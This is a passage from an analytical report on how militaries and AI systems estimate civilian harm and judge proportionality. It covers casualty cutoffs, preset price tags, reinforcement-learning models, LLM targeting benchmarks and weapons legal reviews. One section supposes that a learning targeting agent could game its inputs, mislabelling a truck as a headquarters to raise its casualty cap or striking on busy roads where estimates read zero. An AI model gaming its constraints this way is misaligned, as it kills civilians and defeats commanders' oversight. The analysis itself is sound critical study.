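An estimate of civilian harm can be far too low, as it was for a US strike in Mosul in March 2017. Defense Daily reports that a bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the military's investigator concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

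### A limit on who may decide

The number at level 5 is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. Under the 2015 instruction, the defence secretary or the president set it for each operation. If neither did, regional commanders could set their own. If the estimate exceeded the cutoff, the decision went to the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it.

The cutoff therefore determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was proportionate. The fifth question covers both issues, and the answers can differ. Suppose the cutoff is 5. If four casualties are excessive for a minor target, no commander may lawfully approve the attack, but a higher commander may approve an attack on a major target if ten casualties are not excessive. By its own terms, the instruction neither limits nor increases anyone's obligations under the law of war. Similarly, CICDE (2014),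 the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine, presents damage estimation as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

The cutoffs arose from a dispute about authority. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four unidentified people were near him. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone cell at the time, told Defense Daily that US Central Command held a conference some months later to set the cutoffs in advance, mainly so that commanders could overrule lawyers and other doubters.

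The limit on expected civilian casualties was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets. Gersten said that the limit would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. He later helped run the air campaign against Islamic State and sometimes phoned Central Command at night to ask for a limit of 15. By his account, its head, General Lloyd Austin, left the decision to him every time, so the limit made him stop and ask but did not prevent a strike.

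The Pentagon told Defense Daily in 2021 that it had dropped cutoff values in 2018 because it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cutoff of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, and that it gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, doubted the estimates of civilian deaths. He said the military hardly ever compared predicted deaths with actual ones, and that in 2003 his team had relied on old Iraqi census figures.

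Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, wanted to keep a check of this kind. In his experience, civilian harm fell when commanders had a cutoff of 1 or 5. That may not prove that low cutoffs save lives, because headquarters may set higher cutoffs for fierce urban battles, which would kill more civilians whatever the cutoff. But Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch pointed out that a cutoff did at least make planners discuss civilians before a campaign began.

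US forces still estimate casualties. An August course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes the casualty worksheet and the tables of effects radii. Rules of engagement are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any current operation sets its own numerical limit on acceptable civilian casualties.

Fewer people now check the information behind such estimates. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the Pentagon cut its civilian protection staff from just under 200 to around two dozen. Central Command had warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a US strike hit a school and killed more than 100 children. Early reports on the investigation attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. If the planners did not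 know that the building was a school, no cutoff value would have prevented the strike. A Pentagon proposal from April would restore 70 full-time posts. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military has meanwhile increased its efforts to use AI for both targeting and reducing civilian harm.

### Zając's price tag

Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues that autonomous weapons could respect proportionality if people made the hardest judgements beforehand. A proportionality judgement requires an estimate of the harm, an estimate of the military advantage and a decision on whether the harm is excessive. Zając thinks software could estimate the harm, because this is "physics, not ethics". The other two steps require human understanding, but people can sometimes complete them hours or days before the attack. He proposes three ways to use these advance judgements.

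One option is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. Zając includes most naval combat and almost all air combat in this category, along with combat in deserts, polar regions and fortified zones. The claim about air combat is less certain, because airliners or people on the ground could be hit. Where civilians might be present, an autonomous weapon could take risks that commanders would not ask of a crew, such as letting the enemy shoot first. This would reduce collateral risk, but more of the weapons would be lost.

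Another option is for a commander to assess a particular target and set the most civilian harm that destroying it could justify. The weapon estimates the harm on arrival and strikes only if the estimate is within that limit. Zając compares this to a pilot who carries out a strike under conditions set by superiors. The commander's judgement is valid only for a limited time, because the target's importance can change. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

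The price tag extends this to whole classes of military hardware. Every few days, commanders would set the maximum number of civilian deaths that destroying a generic tank, for example, could justify in a given sector. A weapon could then hunt for tanks without a commander's decision on each one. This limit would reflect only the advantage of destroying almost any tank. If one tank happened to be blocking the route of an offensive, the weapon would have no information about that and would give the tank no extra value, so Zając expects it to hold fire more often than a person would.

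That caution fails if a tank is worth less than the generic value. Zając acknowledges that a weapon would probably not recognise abandoned or broken-down vehicles, and might kill civilians to destroy a vehicle the enemy had already lost. He says commanders should allow for such errors when deciding whether to use the weapon.

Several legal scholars had already rejected the idea of fixed prices. Zając answers them in turn:

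- Marcus Wagner holds that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar station will be worth at a particular moment. Zając agrees if "in advance" means before the war, but not if it means a few hours. Artillery shells and torpedoes, he points out, also take time to arrive. But they take seconds or minutes, so this supports a judgement made shortly before a strike better than a price that lasts for days.
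- Louise Doswald-Beck holds that it is impossible to say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that reasonable people would usually accept one civilian death for a tank and reject a hundred. This leaves everything in between unsettled. He also believes his scheme could meet a stricter standard, which permits only attacks that are clearly proportionate. On that standard, the price of a tank would probably have to stay near the bottom of the range.
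- Daniele Amoroso fears that a price tag would reduce proportionality to counting and miss indirect effects, such as deaths after a power cut. Zając would have staff list power stations and waterworks beforehand and restrict attacks near them.

Zając also argues that following a formula is not inhuman, since doctors use formulas for triage and health authorities used them to distribute COVID vaccines. The comparison is imperfect because triage rules distribute help among people who all need it, while a preset limit on civilian harm sets how many people an attack is allowed to kill, even if the attack does not benefit them.

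Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, explains why numerical limits on civilian harm may spread even if lawyers distrust them. The US Law of War Manual accepts that comparing civilian harm with military advantage does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, but software needs explicit parameters. Vestner expects armed forces to supply them. If allies adopt the same numbers, the law could become more definite, and a number first used to determine who makes the decision might become the accepted meaning of "excessive".

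In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), Winter argues that proportionality is essentially utilitarian and that states could build algorithms for it from Jeremy Bentham's methods for comparing pleasure and pain. Winter sees this as a chance to hold autonomous weapons to tougher standards than the law now demands, but states could just as easily choose permissive values for the algorithms.

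### Reported allowances in Gaza

The closest reported case of acceptable civilian harm being set in advance involves human targets rather than hardware. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that, according to unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, marked suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The officers said that early in the war the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas operative. They said it permitted 100 or more for senior commanders, and about 300 in one case.

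The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published. It denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said its procedures require assessing the expected advantage and harm for each target, not by category, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive.

In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an Israeli military order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack but said its forces had followed the law.

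If the allowance was 20, officers could have applied it in two ways. They could have used it like a US cutoff and still judged every strike below it, although Gersten described a typical value of zero for low-level commanders. Or they could have treated any strike below it as permitted, using the number in place of a proportionality judgement. The military's statement describes individual judgement, while Abraham's sources describe fixed allowances for each rank. The difference matters more when an AI system produces targets quickly, because officers have less time to consider each one.

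### Two attacks and a cap of five

Suppose a designer gives an agent a hard limit of 5 expected civilian casualties per attack, and the agent finds two targets.

| Target | Expected civilian casualties | Military gain | Result under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly empty supply truck beside a bakery | 4 | Trivial | Allowed |
| The headquarters directing a major offensive | 6 | Decisive | Blocked |

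The attack on the truck may be unlawful, because four casualties could well be excessive for destroying a vehicle of little value to the enemy. The attack on the headquarters may be lawful, provided the attackers have taken all feasible precautions and six casualties are not excessive for stopping the offensive. No other cap would block the first attack and allow the second, because any cap that allows six casualties also allows four.

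Under the US procedure, a cutoff of 5 need not cause either mistake. An officer with authority over the truck strike would still have to decide whether four casualties were excessive, and the headquarters strike would go to a higher commander. An agent that uses 5 as a constraint could attack the truck without the officer's judgement and could not attack the headquarters at all. To copy the procedure, a designer would have to make the agent refer attacks above the cutoff to a person, and have a person judge those below it too. But armed forces often want autonomous weapons for situations where communications fail or there is no time to ask.

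A table of caps brings military value into the decision. Arkin's ethical governor used one with five levels, and Zając's price tags would form another. A simple version might look like this:

| Value of the target | Example | Cap on expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Supply truck | 0 |
| Medium | Tank | 2 |
| High | Major headquarters | 10 |

Now the agent does not attack the truck but may attack the headquarters. Testers can check each row separately, and a commander can see how much civilian harm the agent is allowed to cause for each kind of target.

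However, a target's value can change while its row stays the same. The truck might be carrying the last ammunition for a siege, or the headquarters might have moved out that morning. Zając argues that more categories would not remove the problem, because under a scheme that sorts both harm and advantage into marginal, moderate and substantial, people have to argue about what "moderate" means.

The table, like a casualty cap added to CONCORD's limits, does not make the agent minimise harm. An agent whose reward ignores civilians could attack the headquarters by day, with six expected casualties, even if a night attack would be just as effective with only one expected.

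The expected number of casualties also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An expected six casualties might mean that about six people will almost certainly be hurt, or that there is a 5% chance of hurting 120. A commander might accept one and refuse the other. Because the caps apply to single attacks, an agent that destroyed 40 tanks could also cause 80 casualties without exceeding its limit of 2 per attack. Zając quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, according to which a coordinated attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". By that standard, someone would have to add up the harm across the whole operation.

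Training can also teach a learning agent to exploit the inputs to the table. An agent that classifies its own targets can raise the cap from 0 to 10 by labelling a truck as a headquarters. It may learn to do this if training rewards it for destroying targets and doesn't penalise mislabelling. The US method of estimating casualties omits traffic that nobody can predict, so an agent trained with that method could learn to hit vehicles on busy roads, where its estimate may be zero, instead of waiting until they park beside a house.

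## Training agents to judge proportionality

A designer could train a model to judge whether the harm from each attack would be excessive, instead of fixing a casualty limit in advance. Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands tried this in two papers for a 2026 conference on cyber warfare. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* uses one learning algorithm, and *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* uses two others. The best models agreed with a set of expert rules in every case, but they had trained on those same cases, and the training program already contained the rules.

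### Fifty-four situations

Maathuis describes every attack by four attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Injury to civilians | Low, medium, high |
| Civilian deaths | Low, medium, high |
| Damage to civilian objects | Yes, no |
| Military advantage | Low, medium, high |

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 situations. In training, the program draws one at random and the model answers "proportional" or "disproportional". The model earns 10 points if its answer matches the expert rule and loses 10 otherwise.

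Neither paper prints the rules. The first paper's results show only that the rules classify 34 situations as proportional and 20 as disproportional. In a second version, the injury attribute covers psychological as well as physical harm, and the split becomes 32 to 22. The number of situations stays at 54 because both kinds of injury share one level. A rating of "high" therefore doesn't distinguish an attack that would maim people from one that would traumatise them.

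The papers also do not define the levels in numbers. The scale for deaths has no level for "none", so an attack that would kill nobody presumably counts as "low", along with attacks that would kill a few people. Whoever sets the boundary between "low" and "medium" makes much of the judgement before the model receives the case.

### How the models learn the rules

Q-learning keeps a value for each answer in each situation, 108 numbers in all, which start at zero. After every answer it updates one of them:

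new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value)

Maathuis sets the learning rate α to 0.1 and the discount factor γ to 0.9 in the first version. The model outputs the answer with the higher value 90% of the time and a random answer the other 10%.

If a situation is disproportional under the rules and the model first answers "proportional", it loses 10 points and the value of that answer falls from 0 to −1. The other answer, still at 0, now has the higher value, so the model will normally give it next time. Because there are only two possible answers and the rule never changes, a single guess reveals the right one. When situations are drawn at random, it takes about 247 draws on average to reach all 54 at least once.

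The term for the next situation contributes nothing useful, because the program draws that situation at random regardless of the model's answer. If training ran long enough, the right answer would be worth 100 and the wrong one 80 in every situation. Maathuis suggests using the gap between the two values to check whether learning has finished. The gap could not show how close a case was, because it would end up at 20 for both a borderline attack and a massacre.

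SARSA, short for state-action-reward-state-action, works like Q-learning but uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which several of the air combat systems use, instead assigns a probability to each action and limits how far each update can change it.

| Method | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy, with psychological harm |
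|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| Always answering "proportional" | 63% | 59% |

The last row is calculated from the splits in the first paper, assuming both papers use the same rules. SARSA did worse than both the figure in that row and a coin toss. Maathuis attributes this to too little exploration and to errors that build up when a model learns from its own estimates.

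Another of SARSA's results casts doubt on this explanation. In the first version, its reward settled at about +48 per training episode. But a model that is right 44% of the time should lose 1.2 points per answer on average (0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 10 = −1.2), so its total could not settle well above zero. Either one of the two figures is wrong or the accuracy test used different labels from the training, so the 44% accuracy is poor evidence against SARSA.

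### What 100% accuracy measures

The program that awards the points must already contain the expert answer to every situation. A lookup table of those answers would therefore score 100% without training. The table would also fit on two printed pages, so a lawyer could check, for example, that a disproportionate attack never becomes proportionate when it causes more deaths for the same advantage.

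These models learn each situation separately, so they cannot handle cases that nobody has labelled, which is often why learning is useful. If Maathuis had left a situation out of training, Q-learning would have kept a value of zero for both answers, leaving no basis for choosing between them. Maathuis acknowledges that overfitting may be a problem and proposes adding other variables and data, incomplete information, and neural networks, which can generalise.

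The accuracy figure measures how closely a model's answers match the rules, not whether the rules are right, which a court would have to ask. If a rule wrongly classified the bombing of a crowded market as proportional, a model that gave the same answer would receive its 10 points and count as correct. The two versions of the Q-learning model give different answers in at least two of the 54 rows, yet both are 100% accurate because Maathuis marked each against its own rules.

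Language models increasingly help with military planning. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether their plans comply with legal principles such as proportionality, which three experts in military law turned into checklists. The researchers gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and a panel of three language models marked the resulting plans against the checklists. Compliance ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

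These scores are more informative than Maathuis's because the nine models did not train on the checklists. But the scores still measure agreement with three experts, as interpreted by the panel of three models. Those three were also among the nine tested, and they finished first, second and fourth.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measures how language models choose targets, without claiming that there is a correct answer. Three older models chose targets in 90 simulated crises, and Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects separately from the civilian casualties that the models were prepared to accept. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty value of the strikes rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. This rise shows commanders that a model's tolerance for harm can change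 during an operation, but the later strikes were not necessarily disproportionate, since more may have been at stake by then.

### Explicit tests with learned inputs

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, a group in Amsterdam, propose using learning for only part of the judgement. Their paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* divides a hypothetical targeting system into two parts. One part may use neural networks to find possible attacks, predict their results and estimate their military advantage and civilian harm. The other applies legal tests written as formulas. The group refined the design in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023).

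Zurek and colleagues conclude that the tests should be transparent but that the estimates used in them can come from less transparent methods. In their view, the law expects a commander who bombs a hotel where the enemy's leaders are meeting to explain what advantage and harm the attack was expected to bring, and why the harm was not excessive. The commander need not state the exact weight given to each additional waiter injured. A commander could also delegate a single test, such as harm minimisation, and apply the others personally.

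The hotel example, with invented numbers, shows how the system makes a decision. Intelligence reports place the enemy's leaders there this evening. The system generates possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and timing, and discards any aimed at civilians. It then predicts the possible results of each remaining attack.

Suppose a small missile aimed at the meeting room has two possible outcomes. There is an 80% chance that it kills the leaders and 5 civilians, and killing the leaders is worth 100 points of military advantage. There is a 20% chance that it hits the restaurant instead, killing 10 civilians and gaining no advantage. The expected advantage is 0.8 × 100 = 80 points, and the expected harm is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 civilian deaths. The system does the same calculation for the other attacks.

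| Attack | Expected advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per point of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb on the hotel | 90 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Small missile into the meeting room | 80 | 6 | 0.075 |
| Missile at the leaders' convoy afterwards | 60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Bomb on a radio mast outside town | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The proportionality test in the first paper is

harm / advantage ≤ p

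where p is the highest acceptable ratio. Neither paper gives a value for p. If it is 0.1, only the large bomb fails. The commander has also set a goal of at least 50 points, which rules out the radio mast. A further test asks whether another attack offers a similar advantage for less harm. None does here if "similar" means within five points. Assume that all the weapons are lawful under the relevant treaties.

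The last test, harm minimisation, keeps the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. That is the radio mast attack, which has already failed the commander's goal. Zurek and colleagues require an attack to pass every test and allow the tests to run in parallel, so the system recommends no attack, even though the convoy attack meets the goal and passes the proportionality test. The system would choose the convoy if it minimised harm only among the attacks that pass the other tests. If it instead ranked those attacks by advantage, it would choose the hotel missile, which has twice as many expected deaths.

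The 2023 paper contains another problem that readers can find with a pencil. It replaces harm with a value for civilians that falls as harm rises, and prints the proportionality test as

advantage ≤ p × value for civilians

For a given level of harm, an attack now fails the test if its military advantage is too large, which is backwards. The first paper states the test correctly. A similar error in the labels used to train a neural network would be much harder to notice, which is a good reason to write the legal tests down.

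Written tests do not specify where the numbers come from, however. Zurek and colleagues suggest calculating advantage and harm with a formula, or training a model on results that people have rated. If the raters valued killing the leaders at 60 points instead of 100, the hotel missile would have an expected advantage of 48 and a ratio of 0.125, so it would fail the proportionality test. The convoy attack would pass with a ratio of 0.083, but its expected advantage of 36 would fall short of the commander's goal. The system would then have no acceptable attack on the leaders, even though the formulas were unchanged.

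Zurek and colleagues cite an earlier conference paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), which reports experiments with some of the tests, but they say that the main difficulty is valuing the harm and the advantage. They call this the most controversial part of their approach.

The module that estimates military advantage is the hardest part to verify. Kwik and colleagues would check the legal tests by formal and legal analysis, and the learned parts by their statistical accuracy. Testers can measure the accuracy of a module that recognises aircraft because they can find out what each aircraft really was. They have no way to establish the true military advantage of killing a general, so they can only measure how well the module agrees with its raters.

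*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human and an AI assessing proportionality together. In its model, military advantage depends partly on authority within the team, rather than on the target alone. During the simulation, the advantage fell below zero while collateral damage stayed high.

### Whether proportionality can be computed

Critics of such systems point out that military advantage and civilian life have no common unit. A program can divide deaths by points of advantage only after someone has created a scale for those points. The ratio looks like a measurement, but it depends on a moral choice made in setting that scale.

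They also object that the meaning of "excessive" depends on the situation, including facts that no designer thought to list. A machine can apply a speed limit, but "excessive" is closer to an instruction to drive reasonably. A trained model judges a new attack by its resemblance to past cases, and the resemblance may leave out the one fact that matters, such as a ceasefire due to start in an hour. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues more generally that following laws is far more demanding than it appears, because rules differ in kind, words vary in meaning, and applying a rule can require reasoning about the whole situation.

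Language models show a related weakness. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military doctrine, the best models scored above 93% in most categories, including rules of engagement and target identification, but scored lower on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

The third objection is that reasonable commanders can disagree, and the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide with the information available at the time. Zurek and colleagues give the example of an enemy headquarters meeting in either a hotel full of civilians or a museum full of art, where two reasonable commanders might reach opposite decisions and both act lawfully. Training a model with one label per case means marking one of those decisions as wrong. Averaging the commanders' ratings would not help much, because the average might be a view that neither holds.

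Defenders reply that commanders compare harm and advantage whenever they approve or refuse a strike, with or without a common unit. With an explicit model, one can at least check whether they do so consistently. Suppose a commander approves the hotel missile, with 6 expected deaths for 80 points, and a week later refuses an attack like the one on the convoy, with 3 deaths for 60 points. The approval implies that p is at least 0.075 and the refusal implies that it is below 0.05, so no value of p fits both decisions.

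The commander may have been inconsistent, perhaps because the second target seemed less urgent after a bad week. Or something may be missing from the numbers, such as doubts about the intelligence. The model's output does not show which explanation is right, but it gives a legal adviser a specific question to ask. Using a model this way does not require giving it authority to approve attacks or agreeing on the right value of p.

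Some comparisons do not need p. Zurek and colleagues note that all commanders would prefer 5 civilian deaths to 10. If two attacks offer the same advantage, a program can recommend the less harmful one without assigning a value to a life. This is enough to apply the treaty's rule on choosing between similar targets and part of the duty to minimise harm. The disagreement about a common unit matters most for proportionality itself and for choices where less harm also means less advantage, such as the one between the hotel and the convoy.

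The two sides also disagree about the standard a machine would have to meet. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers and call scholars who think machines will never comply with IHL "techno-pessimists". If the law concerns only results, a system that causes excessive harm less often than people do is an improvement, even if it understands nothing. But a program would not satisfy a law that requires a responsible person to weigh each attack, even if it always gave the right answer. Article 57 of the treaty supports the second reading to some extent, since it places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

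That reading still leaves room for software that helps commanders judge. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2024), of the US Air Force, argues that armed forces have a moral obligation to improve commanders' predictions of the good and harm an attack will do, whenever they can. Software could serve that purpose by better estimating how many people are in the hotel, but not by labeling the attack "proportional", because the label contains no prediction that the commander could use.

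### How advice changes the judgement

A commander who makes the final decision may still be influenced by the program. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) identifies two familiar biases as likely to matter especially for decision aids: people respond to how a choice is framed, and they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An officer who first reads that an attack is "proportional" may look for reasons to agree instead of asking how many people could die and what the attack would gain.

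Experiments on military users are scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

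Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference, but cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust and suggest that military education may help.

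A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference between the groups is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when AI tools were less familiar.

The effect of the description is more troubling for proportionality. The cadets gave the advice more weight when the description mentioned "extensive testing". But the experimenters varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the phrase was no evidence that the advice was right. A commander who hears that a proportionality model is 100% accurate might also give its advice more weight, without knowing that the figure measures agreement with 54 rows of rules.

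Rejecting good advice can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The crew could have checked whether the aircraft was civilian. A commander who doubts a proportionality verdict has no comparable fact to check, and so needs to see the estimates behind the verdict.

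According to research summarised by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective safeguards make people engage critically with an aid's output and verify it independently. For proportionality, a headquarters could require commanders to record their own estimates of harm and advantage, and their verdict, before the program displays anything. Investigators could then see how often commanders changed their minds and whether they gave a reason. The same research found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, so commanders may need this precaution most once they have come to trust a program.

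## What a legal review can check in a learning agent

Before a commander can rely on a learning agent to choose targets, most states must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this of any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A reviewer can read the agent's objectives and order tests of its behaviour. Keeping mission success and collateral risk as separate objectives makes both tasks easier, but it doesn't help the agent recognise a civilian.

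### Who has to review what

Article 36 binds the states that have ratified the Protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but US policy requires legal reviews of new weapons, and the ICRC considers such reviews critical for every state. The article does not prescribe a review method. It also does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders seldom see a review.

A legal review covers the normal or expected use of a weapon, while Article 57 governs each attack. The two are easy to separate for a rifle, because the reviewer approves the weapon and a soldier later decides whom to shoot. When an agent picks its own targets, training has already settled part of that decision, so the reviewer has to examine choices the user would normally make.

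It is less clear whether a planning aid such as CONCORD needs a review, though "means or method of warfare" is a broader phrase than "weapon". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. On that view, software that plans strikes would need approval even if a person launches every missile.

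### The American directive

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with some exemptions. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), those who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

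The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. A defence official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop".

The 2012 version defined a failure that reviewers should look for, the "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the definition as including collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. These are three different standards, so a tester who counts all unintended engagements together can't tell an unlawful strike from a lawful one that broke an order.

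On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, CSIS reports. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and public sources do not show whether the Pentagon has since issued it. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. His first question was about friendly fire, which concerns losses on one's own side.

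Legal review may matter more as other restraints weaken. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If suppliers can no longer restrict how the Pentagon uses their models, more depends on who decides what is lawful and what evidence they use.

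### Predictability and the states that disagree

The ICRC published its position paper on autonomous weapons in October 2025 and again in March 2026. The user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike, so the ICRC concludes that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. That is feasible only if the area, duration and types of target are tightly limited.

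The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians. The ICRC points out that militaries already use most autonomous weapons roughly this way, with a human supervisor who can intervene.

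One argument in the paper could undermine the use of test statistics. The behaviour of a complex swarm may be predictable only as a probability distribution, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a swarm. Applied to all weapons, this argument would rule out artillery, because shells also scatter at random. However, they scatter around a point the gunner has chosen, whereas an agent that makes an error might strike a bus ten kilometres from the nearest radar. A low violation rate is therefore more reassuring when testers also know what the rare violations look like.

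Several military powers reject new binding rules. Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments at the UN conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, so two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

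A committee of the UN General Assembly voted on the dispute on 29 October 2026 and called for negotiations on an instrument. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, counts 163 states in favour, nine abstaining and five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a large majority.

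That happened at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. A committee chair had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. Jurist reports that the conference instead told its expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the conference put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. So for at least two more years, national reviews will probably remain the main legal check on these weapons before anyone uses them.

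### Matching legal rules to forms of objective

A reviewer will want to know whether an agent's objectives have the same form as the law. Three types of objective partly match legal rules. A hard constraint corresponds to a flat prohibition, a balance struck case by case to proportionality, and a ranking to the duty to choose the less harmful of similar targets.

A hard constraint can protect a marked hospital, but many prohibitions depend on facts that sensors do not measure. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. The law protects the thief from attack if the motive is to sell the weapons for personal gain, but the thief is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. The two thefts could look identical on camera, so no constraint based only on the image can distinguish them.

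A soldier can also gain legal protection from attack within seconds by surrendering. Someone laying down a rifle to surrender moves much like someone about to raise it to fire. A constraint that checks a target's status only at launch would not account for a surrender after that point.

Proportionality has no fixed weights for a designer to copy, and the balance also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose three radars protect an airfield. Destroying one is worth 1 point of military advantage and destroying two is worth 2, but destroying all three opens the way to the airfield and is worth 9. Each strike is expected to cause two civilian casualties. Suppose also that the commander accepts at most one expected casualty per point.

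Judged separately, each strike fails, with two casualties for 1 point. Judged together, they pass, with six casualties for 9 points. If each strike has only an 80% chance of destroying its radar, the expected advantage falls to about 5.5 points and the combined attack fails too:

0.512 × 9 + 0.384 × 2 + 0.096 × 1 ≈ 5.5

The three probabilities are the chances of destroying three, two and one of the radars. Several states, including the United States, France and Britain, hold that military advantage must be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as coordinated attacks on an air defence system, but not for unrelated strikes that one weapon makes during the same flight. A designer who adds up rewards over a whole flight has already chosen to assess all its strikes together, perhaps without noticing.

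The duty to choose between similar targets resembles a ranking that puts military advantage first. The agent keeps the targets whose advantage is close to the best and then picks the least harmful. The difficulty is defining "similar", which could mean, for example, within five points of the best.

| Target | Military advantage | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 |
| B | 95 | 3 |
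| C | 90 | 1 |

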